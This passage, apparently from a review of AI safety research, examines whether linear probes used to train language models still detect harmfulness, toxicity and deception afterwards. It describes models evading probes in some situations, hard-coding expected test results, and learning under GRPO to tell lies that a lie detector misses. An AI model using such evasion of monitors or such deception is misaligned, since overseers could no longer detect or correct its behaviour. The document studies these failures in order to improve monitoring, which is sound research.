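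A commenter on Nanda's post distinguishes drift that refitting can follow from a worse outcome, in which the representation changes so much that refitting no longer helps. Belrose and colleagues proved that this worse outcome occurs for linear probes if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept. In that case, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the average of the losses at two scores is never lower than the loss at the average score, as is true of the logistic loss.

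One half of the proof starts with any linear probe. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on the texts that contain the concept is at least the loss at its average score on those texts. Because the probe is linear, that average score is the score it gives to their average activation. The same holds for the texts without the concept. If the two average activations are equal, both groups have the same average score, and a probe that gave this score to every text would do at least as well.

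For the other half, suppose the averages differ. Let p be the share of texts that contain the concept, μ₁ their average activation, and μ₀ the average activation of the rest. With the logistic loss, the best constant guess has w = 0 and a value of b for which σ(b) = p. The slope of the expected loss with respect to w at that point is

p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁)

When the averages μ₀ and μ₁ differ, the gradient of the loss isn't zero, so moving w slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. Some linear probe therefore has a lower loss than the constant guess.

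Activations can still distinguish toxic texts from harmless ones when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose toxic texts produce activations (h₁, h₂) of (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and harmless texts produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so logistic regression gives every text a probability of 0.5. But the product h₁h₂ is 1 for every toxic text and −1 for every harmless one, so a non-linear probe can separate them without error.

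This result doesn't extend to accuracy, which isn't a convex loss. On the same four points, a linear rule that flags a text when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1 classifies three correctly, while a constant guess gets two. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because its loss is lowest for a constant prediction.

Overall performance can also be at chance even when a linear probe could detect the concept within groups of texts. Suppose that in conversations about politics, toxic texts score 3 and harmless ones 2, while in conversations about sport, toxic texts score 0 and harmless ones −1. If a third of the toxic texts and two thirds of the harmless ones are about politics, both classes average 1, and a linear probe fitted to all the texts learns nothing. Yet a threshold of 2.5 separates the classes perfectly for politics, and −0.5 does so for sport.

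He, Li and colleagues (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026) found such a case in chest X-rays. They took the vectors that image models had computed and used the method from *LEACE* to remove linear information about whether the patient had a chest tube. A classifier fitted to the erased vectors of all patients then did worse than a guess from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They also point out that this kind of erasure is guaranteed only on the data used to compute it and may not carry over fully to new data.

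Training is unlikely to produce exact linear erasure by accident, because the two average activations would have to match in every number. But the remaining difference could still be too small for a probe fitted on a few hundred examples to detect. Erasing a concept can also have little effect on performance at a task that doesn't need it. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, linear classifiers could no longer predict the person's gender, but accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

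No practical type of probe is guaranteed to find everything, so the obvious remedy of adding a non-linear probe is only partial. Belrose and colleagues note that, in the worst case, activations could carry encrypted information that no feasible classifier could decode. But a model has to decode the information to act on it. If the layers after a given point can extract a concept and use it, a classifier as powerful as those layers could in principle do the same. That guarantee is weak for a small probe at an early layer, where most of the network's computation is still to come. Near the output, little computation remains, so a simple probe can read whatever determines the next word, but knowing that the word will be "yes" doesn't reveal whether that answer is a lie.

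Real models may also be easier to probe than the four-point example. In informal experiments, language models that represented two features linearly often also had a direction for whether exactly one of them was present, even when they had no obvious use for it. A linear probe could use such a direction to separate the four points. Premise 2 is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed, for concepts that a model actively uses.

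### Premise 3: it will also find it in use

Developers usually test a fresh probe on held-out examples, which tend to come from the same source as the fitting data. The main test in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for example, uses 250 further examples of each class from the same distribution as the fitting data, though the paper also reports tests on other data. A good result shows that the probe has learned more than the particular examples it was fitted on, but not that it will recognise the concept in a different kind of text. The 2025 finding is a problem for premise 3 in particular, because the models in *Neural Chameleons* evaded freshly fitted probes in situations that the fitting examples did not represent.

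Suppose probe C catches 98% of toxic replies in ordinary conversations but only 10% in long role-playing games, and none of the developer's labelled examples come from role-play. She measures a recall of 98%. If half of the toxic replies in actual use occur in role-play, the true recall is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 10% = 54%

The gap depends on how common the missing kind is:

| Share of toxic replies from role-play | Measured recall | True recall | Missed per 1,000 toxic replies |
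|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 20 |
| 1% | 98% | 97% | 29 |
| 10% | 98% | 89% | 108 |
| 50% | 98% | 54% | 460 |

A larger test set from the same source doesn't help, because it only measures the 98% more precisely. Even a perfect result would mislead. Suppose C catches all 300 toxic replies in a test set. If it missed 1% of such replies, the probability of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the miss rate is no more than about 1%, but only for replies drawn in the same way as those 300. If she had drawn 300 toxic replies at random from a service where half occur in role-play, a probe with the recall figures in the table would have missed well over a hundred.

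A probe can fail like this even when the concept is linearly readable everywhere. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 for toxic texts and −1 for harmless ones in every kind of conversation. In ordinary conversations the second number is equal to the first, and in role-play it has the opposite sign:

| | Toxic | Harmless | Score h₁ + h₂, toxic | Score h₁ + h₂, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
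| Ordinary conversation | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 2 | −2 |
| Role-play | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

In the developer's data the two numbers always agree, so the data can't determine which one the probe should use. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives them equal weight. The resulting probe classifies ordinary conversations perfectly but is useless in role-play, where it gives toxic and harmless texts the same scores. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation would use only h₁ and work in both. In this example, premises 1 and 2 are true and the model has not hidden anything.

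Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents are good evidence that a probe doesn't always need examples of the exact case it has to catch. Anthropic fitted them on small, generic datasets, the smallest with only two examples. The data contained no information about the cue that set off the bad behaviour or about what that behaviour would be, but the probes still detected it. However, those models had not been trained against probes, and Anthropic itself cautioned that the behaviour may have been unusually easy to find.

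Probe-based optimization can make generalisation matter more, because it changes which cases are left. Suppose the model originally writes 1,000 toxic replies a week, 900 in ordinary conversations and 100 in role-play. Probe C has a recall of 98% in ordinary conversations and 10% in role-play, so it would catch about 892 of them, or 89%. The developer then trains the model against probe A, which also misses most toxic replies in role-play. Training removes 95% of the toxic replies in ordinary conversations and none of those in role-play, so 45 and 100 remain. C would now catch about 54 of these 145, or 37%. The model has become much less toxic, but most of its remaining toxic replies are in role-play, where C misses 90% of them. C's recall on the developer's test set is still 98%.

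## Experiments in which fresh probes recovered the concept

Two studies trained language models against probes and then fitted fresh probes to the finished models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, covers harmfulness and dishonesty in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Wehner and Fritz studied toxicity in a 1-billion-parameter model. In both studies, fresh linear probes could still detect the concept after probe-based training. In the toxicity study, fresh probes performed worst after a training run that used no probe.

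### Training against harmfulness and dishonesty probes

To measure whether training reduces a behaviour, the Zurich and Tübingen researchers needed models that show it. For harmfulness they used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct altered so that it no longer refuses requests. For dishonesty they used an unaltered Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

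They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and gave every token the label of its whole answer. With y = 1 for harmful and y = −1 for benign, a single linear probe minimises the average hinge loss over tokens:

max(0, 1 − y·z)

A harmful token with a score of z = 0.4 costs 0.6, and one that scores 1 or more costs nothing. When the researchers trained the model, they wanted every token it wrote to score low, so the loss became

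average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

The token with a score of 0.4 now costs 1.4, and the cost reaches zero at z = −1.

The second term, the KL anchor, measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's, so training favours changes that leave everyday behaviour alone. If the original gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The researchers set β to 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. A shift of that size across ordinary text would therefore add about 2 to Llama's loss, more than the probe term adds for the token above.

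Training on harmfulness took at most 50 steps. At each step the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, the probe scored the tokens at layer 19, and the researchers updated a small set of added weights. Training on dishonesty took 30 steps and used probes at 16 layers. Its labelled examples came from the part of Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers, where models lie because someone told them to.

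### Frozen and updated probes

With frozen probes, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. The researchers measured compliance using StrongREJECT, which scores how much usable help a response gives with a harmful request, from 0 to 1. On 100 test prompts, the score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe.

Continuously updated probes brought it down much further. So did a third regime, in which the researchers discarded the probe after every step and fitted a new one from scratch. From each run they picked the version of the model with the lowest StrongREJECT score among those that kept at least 95% of the original's performance on general tests. The table gives that version's StrongREJECT score on 40 prompts from a different set, and the AUROC of a fresh linear probe:

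| Trained against | Mistral: StrongREJECT | Mistral: fresh probe | Llama: StrongREJECT | Llama: fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, new at each step | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
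| 16 non-linear probes, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes, new at each step | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The models vary enormously in harmfulness, but fresh probes reach nearly the same AUROC on all of them. A new probe can therefore still find the concept after an old one has stopped working. However, AUROC is almost useless for telling whether the behaviour has changed. A fresh probe scored 0.88 both on a Mistral model that still complied with most harmful requests and on one that rarely did.

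A model can get a low StrongREJECT score without refusing. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the responses from the versions trained with continuously updated probes. These models instead answered a harmless version of the question, appeared to comply without giving anything usable, or produced broken text, which was especially common with Mistral. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, for example, the trained Llama model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe.

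In a harmless recipe, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but it could equally be a false alarm. A monitor that uses the highest token score in a response might flag the recipe, and the fresh probe may have partly learned the vocabulary of dangerous topics.

In the honesty experiments, the researchers tested only probes that they refitted during training. They used 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether the model contradicts them under pressure. One prompt is a demand for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones. The answers stayed coherent. These figures are probably somewhat too high,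 because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the most honest version of the model from each run.

Fresh linear probes distinguished honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 on the model trained against one linear probe and 0.99 on the model trained against the group of non-linear probes. The AUROC on the original model was also 0.99.

### How far the representation moved

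The frozen probe's scores for harmful and benign answers fell together until both were below the threshold, but the two classes remained separate. The probe's ability to rank harmful answers above benign ones therefore declined less than its ability to flag them at the original threshold. A new threshold might have restored much of its performance without a new probe. Wehner and Fritz suspected the same of their own frozen probes.

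The probes that the researchers refitted during training turned by up to about 90° from their original direction, but the angle between two probes is a poor measure of how far the concept has moved. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes all read the same unchanged model, yet their average cosine similarity was 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 76°. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) covers four base models and successors trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated in the successors, but probes from the base models still worked on them.

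Each AUROC figure in the table comes from the layer that gave the best result. Choosing the best of about thirty layers on the test data slightly inflates every figure, including the original model's, so the comparison remains roughly fair. The choice could still hide a loss at particular layers, so the researchers also fitted a fresh probe at every layer after every training step. These probes could still detect harmfulness almost everywhere, but detection became harder at some later layers when the researchers had trained the model against a new probe at each step. An earlier conference abstract on the same kind of experiment, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, made the stronger claim that fresh probes succeeded "at every layer".

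### Data unlike the fitting data

The researchers ran their main test of the fresh probes on data similar to the data used to fit them. They also tested the probes on other sources, with 100 examples per class. Each cell in the table below gives the results for the original model, then for a model trained against one continuously updated linear probe, then for a model trained against 16 non-linear ones.

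| | Prompts used to train the model | Prompts used to evaluate it | Independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.97 → 0.96, 0.91 | 0.96 → 0.96, 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.99, 0.97 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.98 → 0.97, 1.00 | 0.96 → 0.97, 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.93, 0.94 |
| Qwen, dishonesty | 1.00 → 0.99, 1.00 | 0.73 → 0.72, 0.69 | 1.00 → 1.00, 0.99 |

These results are the study's best evidence that the fresh probes learned more than the quirks of one dataset, but some of the tests may be easy. The independent harmfulness data contrast dangerous requests with everyday instructions, so a probe could do well by recognising the topic. Mistral's probes scored about 0.1 higher on these data than on held-out BeaverTails answers, which suggests an easier contrast. The evaluation prompts are a better test because their benign half includes questions that only look dangerous, and the probes still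 scored 0.96 or 0.97.

Mistral's figure fell from 0.97 to 0.91, the largest drop in the table, on the kind of prompt that training had targeted most strongly. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But Llama's figure rose in the same test, so there is no consistent pattern.

The evaluation data for dishonesty are the MASK prompts. A fresh probe was weak on them both before and after the model was trained against probes, so that training didn't cause the weakness. The probe had been trained on lies that models told on instruction, and it transferred poorly to lies told under pressure. Its 0.99 on Liars' Bench is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on lies in general. The model became more honest on MASK even though the probes could barely detect lies there.

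The trained model also didn't write most of this text. The BeaverTails answers are stored, and the original model wrote the answers to the training prompts. The models trained against frozen probes still gave many harmful answers, so a harder test was possible, in which a probe fitted on stored answers has to identify the harmful answers among those the model wrote itself.

### What the AUROC figures mean for a monitor

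An AUROC close to the original model's is only as good as the original. For harmfulness on BeaverTails, that was 0.88 or 0.89. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, the recall at a 1% false positive rate is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Real scores won't fit this exactly, but it gives a sense of scale:

| AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
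|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19% |
| 0.88 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.98 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

On these assumptions, a monitor with the fresh harmfulness probes would miss at least two thirds of harmful answers like those in BeaverTails. The dishonesty probes would do much better, but the drop from 0.99 to 0.98 would still lower their recall by 11 percentage points. The study reports no recall figures for its fresh probes, so the actual loss is unknown.

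In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted four kinds of linear monitor to two open models, updated the models in ordinary ways, and applied the old monitors to the updated models. The median AUROC of the harmfulness monitors fell by 0.024, while their median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. For monitors that detect high-stakes situations, the falls were 0.014 and about 12 points. These probes were frozen, but the gap between the two measures does not depend on when a probe was fitted.

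Sampling error also limits how small a loss the study could detect. With 250 examples per class, as in the main test, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.016. The comparison with the original model is more precise if both models process the same examples, because an unusually hard example then lowers both scores. Even so, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in these tables could easily be due to chance, and a difference of 0.03 might be.

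### Toxicity in Gemma-3-1B

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers compared their fresh probes only with the original model, not with a model that had undergone another kind of training. Wehner and Fritz included that second comparison. They used a Gemma-3-1B model without safety training because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gave toxic replies.

Their first experiment used preference training. For each prompt, direct preference optimization takes a chosen and a rejected reply and minimises

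−log σ(β · [log(P(chosen)/P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))])

Here P is the probability that the current model gives to a reply, P₀ is the original model's probability, and β is 0.1. At the start P equals P₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the chosen reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.626. An ordinary text classifier picked the chosen and rejected replies in one run, a single probe picked them in another, and the average of ten probes picked them in the third.

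In the second experiment, penalised fine-tuning, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. This imitates a situation where a developer wants a model to learn from unfiltered internet text without picking up its tone. In the run with ten probes, they used one probe at a time, cycling through all ten.

After each run they measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of two held-out probes and of two fresh ones:

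| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
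| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies to 22% or 23% of the prompts. All three kinds of preference training reduced this substantially, and fine-tuning on toxic comments increased it with or without the penalty.

In the fine-tuning runs, the probes used in training lost a little accuracy and the fresh ones didn't. This looks like mild evasion that refitting undoes, but the training put only weak pressure on the model to evade the probes. The trained models had a perplexity of about 33 on the comments, which means a prediction loss of about 3.5 per token (ln 33), while the probe's penalty, which Wehner and Fritz weighted at 1, could never exceed 1. In an appendix they tried weights of up to 1,000, but they report only the share of toxic replies for those runs, so the study doesn't show whether fresh probes would have stayed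 accurate under a stronger penalty.

In the preference runs, which gave the more surprising result, fresh probes reached 0.926 and 0.992 when probes had chosen the preferences, against 0.770 when the text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects. That explanation is speculative. The loss contains only the probabilities of texts, so once the pairs exist, training works the same way whether a probe or the classifier chose them. Any difference must come from which replies each preferred.

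The fresh probes' score of 0.770 may also be partly due to chance. The held-out probes scored 0.866 on the same model, so a linear probe could do at least that well on its activations, and the fresh probes failed to find as good a direction. They may have had too few toxic examples. If Wehner and Fritz fitted them on 500 of the trained model's own replies, as they had fitted the originals, only about 55 were toxic, compared with about 115 before training. But the run with one probe would have had only about 70 toxic replies, and its fresh probes still reached 0.926.

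Wehner and Fritz don't report how many replies they used to compute the AUROC figures. If they used 100, as they did to measure toxicity, about eleven replies from the classifier run were toxic and the standard error of the 0.770 AUROC is about 0.09. The toxicity rates are also uncertain, since the difference between 38% and 35% is only three replies in a hundred, and the rate without a penalty was 38% in the main experiment but 40% in the appendix. Wehner and Fritz used a single random seed throughout and warn that the results are noisy. They also limit their findings to toxicity in a model of this size.

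### Probes can degrade when training uses none

The 0.770 figure is noisy, but it is still a reason for caution when interpreting a failed probe. No probe was used to train this model, and the classifier that chose its training data used only text. A developer who found the same figure after training against probes might conclude that the model had learned to hide toxicity.

Duan found the same problem in old probes in a much larger study, which tested 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed. When he fine-tuned the models with small sets of added weights, 43% of the monitors lost at least 0.05 AUROC. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, only 1.9% lost that much. A loss that large occurred in 57% of monitors for private information but only 8% of monitors for requests the model should refuse. None of the updates involved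 a probe. New probes recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared.

Drift can also be fast. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Correcting for a rotation of the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required corrections that also stretched or skewed the space.

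Fresh probes failed in one case from the same work, where the training objective rewarded the model when its activations resembled a reconstruction made from what a probe could read. The model increased the resemblance in the easiest way, by removing whatever the probe couldn't recover. Freshly fitted probes lost accuracy too, which the researchers interpret as a loss of the information itself. This objective was very different from a penalty on harmfulness, but the result shows that refitting doesn't recover the concept after every kind of training that involves a probe.

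### Why these results are compatible with the 2025 finding

Fresh probes worked in these experiments, whereas *Neural Chameleons* found that models can evade probes fitted after the models were trained. The training had different aims. In *Neural Chameleons*, the models learned to hide concepts only in particular situations. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers rewarded low probe scores on all of the model's answers, and when they refitted the probe at every step, a way of evading one version could fail against the next. Wehner and Fritz's preference training rewarded less toxic text. Neither group's training gave a model any particular reason to be readable by probes in some situations but not others.

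The experiments also test different premises of the argument for fresh probes. The high AUROC figures here support the first two, at least for text like the test data, but *Neural Chameleons* casts doubt on the third, that the probe will also work in use. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that her model hides deception only in certain situations. If such a model is as likely to pass a test on ordinary examples as one that never hides deception, the chance is still 5% after her model passes. Her reason for thinking it unlikely has to come from how she trained the model or from tests in more varied situations.

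Fresh probes can succeed or fail on the same model depending on the examples used to fit them, as happened with the models in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that learned to hard-code expected test results. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, reports that a fresh probe fitted on examples from the coding task detected the hard-coding with an AUROC of 1.00. Probes fitted on general examples of deception from outside the coding task fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, including those fitted after the training.

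## Whether to train on model internals, and with which kind of probe

Fresh probes still worked after both sets of experiments, so training against a probe doesn't always leave a developer unable to monitor the model. But she can't be sure beforehand that fresh probes will work on her own model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and commentators argued about whether anyone should take that risk and which kinds of training increase it.

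### Interpretability as a test set

Opponents of probe-based training want to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, only to examine finished models and never to train them. Developers treat a test set the same way, keeping it out of training so that a good result on it can't come from having trained on it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two of these opponents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, called training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique." *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes Mowshowitz's view as categorical and offers its own results as evidence against it.

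If training on outputs produces a model that only appears honest, the developer can check the reasoning it writes before answering, and if she doubts that too, its activations. A critic who commented on Nanda's post objects that this stops working once she trains on the activations as well. If the warning signs then disappear, she can't tell whether she has removed the behaviour or hidden it, because she has no deeper evidence to check.

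Training against a probe can increase the number of deceptive models that go undetected, even if it makes deception rarer. Suppose 10% of a developer's training runs produce a deceptive model, and a probe she has never trained against catches 90% of those. She then misses a deceptive model in 1% of runs. If training against the probe reduces deceptive models to 3% of runs but lowers the probe's recall to 30%, she misses one in 2.1% of runs (0.03 × 0.7). At that 3% rate, the probe would have to catch more than two thirds of the deceptive models for the training to reduce the number she misses. These numbers are invented, and much of the dispute is about what the real ones are.

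Nanda accepts that training could damage probes in this way, but objects to deciding the question without experiments. He argues that all training optimises some measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on activations. Activations might also help with goals that are hard to specify from outputs, such as acting for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching. He adds that the test set may not be very useful yet, since there are no lie detectors he trusts.

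A recent experiment at Anthropic gives that last doubt some support. The researchers showed AI agents a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked them to judge whether a certain edit to the prompt would change it. Some agents also had a tool that reads the other model's activations. None of them did better than an agent with only the transcript. But predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from catching a lie, so this is weak evidence about deception probes.

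The critic replies that companies should have to show that a method doesn't cause hiding before they adopt it, but expects them to adopt any useful method that nobody has shown to cause it. Nanda answers that outside researchers could easily demonstrate the harm if it exists, and that finding out how dangerous such training is should be a high priority.

### Goodfire's case for shaping training

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to control what a model learns from each piece of data. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* points out that models learn more from data than anyone intended. For example, a model trained on arithmetic problems solved in pirate slang learns both arithmetic and pirate slang. Goodfire would break each training update into components, label them, and apply only the ones the developer wants.

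Deleting the pirate component doesn't work, because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire concedes that naive training against a probe fails for much the same reason, and says it has found methods that hold up better because they don't work against what the model is learning from the data. Nanda has a similar intuition that training usually finds the easiest change that lowers the loss, so a safeguard can work without being unbreakable, as long as the desired behaviour is easier to learn than a way around the safeguard.

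Goodfire suggests answering the test-set objection by training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run all the time, while tools used for a final test can be slow and thorough. Goodfire admits that all such solutions are hypothetical so far, and that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts may fail together. The models in *Neural Chameleons* hid new concepts from new probes, so a second set of probes may not be different enough to serve as the test. Keenan and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because their models mostly failed to evade monitors with a different architecture.

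*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) is a small-scale example of this split. During training, a linear probe detects whether the model relied on a hint in the prompt, and a separate behavioural measure then checks the improvement. This check can show that the improvement isn't just an artefact of the probe, but it doesn't test whether the activations are still readable after training, which is what opponents worry about.

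In the forum thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, one critic predicted that Goodfire would make interpretability harder by training against whatever measures are available. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, replied that he would endorse using the technique to train a frontier model only if there were a strong solution to the test-set problem. The critic welcomed this and supported measuring how large the effects are, but doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it, given its commercial interests. Another forum post, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, asks whether choosing among the components of an update is really different from penalising a detector's alarms, but does not settle the question.

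### Frozen probes, repeated refitting and reinforcement learning

In the discussion of his post, Nanda makes a prediction specific enough to test. He expects that a developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably fit another one afterwards, but he worries about training that refits the probe regularly, for example every 100 steps.

Suppose toxicity raises three separate numbers in an activation, and the frozen probe uses only the first. The model can satisfy the training objective by changing that number, and a fresh probe can still use the other two. If the developer refits the probe during training, the probe switches to the second number, training changes that one too, and the next probe switches to the third. This continues until the model stops writing toxic text or no linear probe can detect toxicity. The theorem in *LEACE* describes the second outcome.

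One commenter doubts that refitting is so much worse, arguing that if the representation has so far moved only in ways that a new linear probe can follow, it will probably continue to. Nanda replies that refitting puts much more pressure on the model to become hard to probe, and that repeated refitting will eventually leave the developer unable to probe it. He also concedes that refitting probably makes the training more effective, which the Zurich and Tübingen results support.

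If Nanda is right, fresh probes should work well after a model is trained against a frozen probe, and less well as the number of refits grows. Results so far support the first prediction, but there is little evidence for the second. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiment, the only sign of it was weaker detection at some later layers when each new probe started from scratch, though the run lasted only 50 steps.

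The experiment also put less pressure on the representation than the three-number example. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refits its probes on the same stored answers throughout, but applies the loss to text that the model writes itself. The model can reduce its loss by writing text that the probe scores differently from the stored harmful answers, while those answers stay just as easy to distinguish from harmless ones. A stricter test would refit the probe on newly labelled replies from the model, over a much longer run.

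One commenter expects that training with gradients through a probe will mostly defeat that one probe, while reinforcement learning, which uses only the probe's score, will find broader changes that defeat other probes too. Nanda is less worried about reinforcement learning because no gradients pass through the probe, though he thinks it could still make a probe fail. Another comment gives some reassurance that a reward model with a linear output is in effect a probe on its own last layer, and training with such reward models has not obviously harmed interpretability.

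Researchers could test this by training one model with gradients through a probe and another by reinforcement learning on the same probe's score, stopping when the score has fallen equally in both. The probe would have to read each model's own activations. If the commenter is right, held-out probes will lose more accuracy on the model trained by reinforcement learning.

The existing evidence is only indirect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses probes to discourage models from earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. In early experiments, probes that average over all tokens or read only the last one became easy to evade as responses grew longer during training, while an attention probe was more robust. This fits the commenter's prediction, since sensitivity to length is a weakness of a whole class of probes.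 Because responses often get longer during reinforcement learning, it is also a reason to consider the training when choosing the type of probe.

A fair test would also need a control run trained without a probe, because reinforcement learning alone can shift a probe's scores. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) applied a frozen probe to models during training that didn't use the probe. A positive score predicts that the answer to a problem is derivable. In ten runs where the model started to bluff, the probe still usually scored derivable problems higher than underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the average score of the underivable problems was between 2 and 13, so the probe now classified most of them as derivable.

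Nanda also expects the effect to depend on the purpose of the training. Teaching a model to write tidier code should do less harm to deception probes than training it not to deceive. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses probes and other interpretability tools to shape a model's style, which is closer to the tidier-code example.

### When a lie detector makes a model honest

Cundy and Gleave found that training with the same kind of lie detector can make a model mostly honest or overwhelmingly deceptive, depending on how the detector is used. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. They fitted the detector on 5% of the data, used it to help label the rest, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the labels.

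One version of the training used DPO. The other used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the model writes eight answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. The quantity it maximises is

reward − β · KL

where β again weights the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Cundy and Gleave varied both β and the detector's recall.

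Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, show the range of outcomes:

| Algorithm | Detector's recall | Comparisons in which the labels favour the lie | Share of lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8–15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 34–38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 17–23% | 15% |

The third column combines the rates at which undetected and detected lies win comparisons. Undetected lies win 73% of them. Cundy and Gleave put the rate for detected lies at 5%, but the rewards they list imply 12%, so the table gives ranges.

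The DPO model lied about as often as its labels favoured lying. The GRPO model with the weaker detector lied far more often than that, and it can't have been lying at random. An undetected lie earns 2 points and a detected one −1, so if the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

If the detector catches 57% of lies (t = 0.57), lying at random earns an average of 0.29 points, well below the 1 point for a truthful answer. Random lying earns more than truthful answers only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. The model had evidently learned to tell lies that the detector misses, and almost all its answers scored below the detection threshold. Cundy and Gleave suggest that GRPO makes this possible because the model gets feedback on several attempts at each prompt, whereas under DPO it learns from only one fixed pair.

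Across all the runs, GRPO models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when the detector's recall was below roughly 70%, and rarely when it was above 90%. DPO models gave deceptive answers less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall. The KL penalty had its clearest effect with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. With β below 0.05, around 90% of the GRPO model's answers were undetected lies, and the share of lies fell towards zero as β increased. The penalty helped because it kept the model close to a reference model that rarely lied. If the reference model were dishonest, the penalty would keep the trained model close to that dishonest behaviour.

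The detector was still of some use even against the most deceptive model in the table. Many of that model's lies scored well above truthful answers but below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

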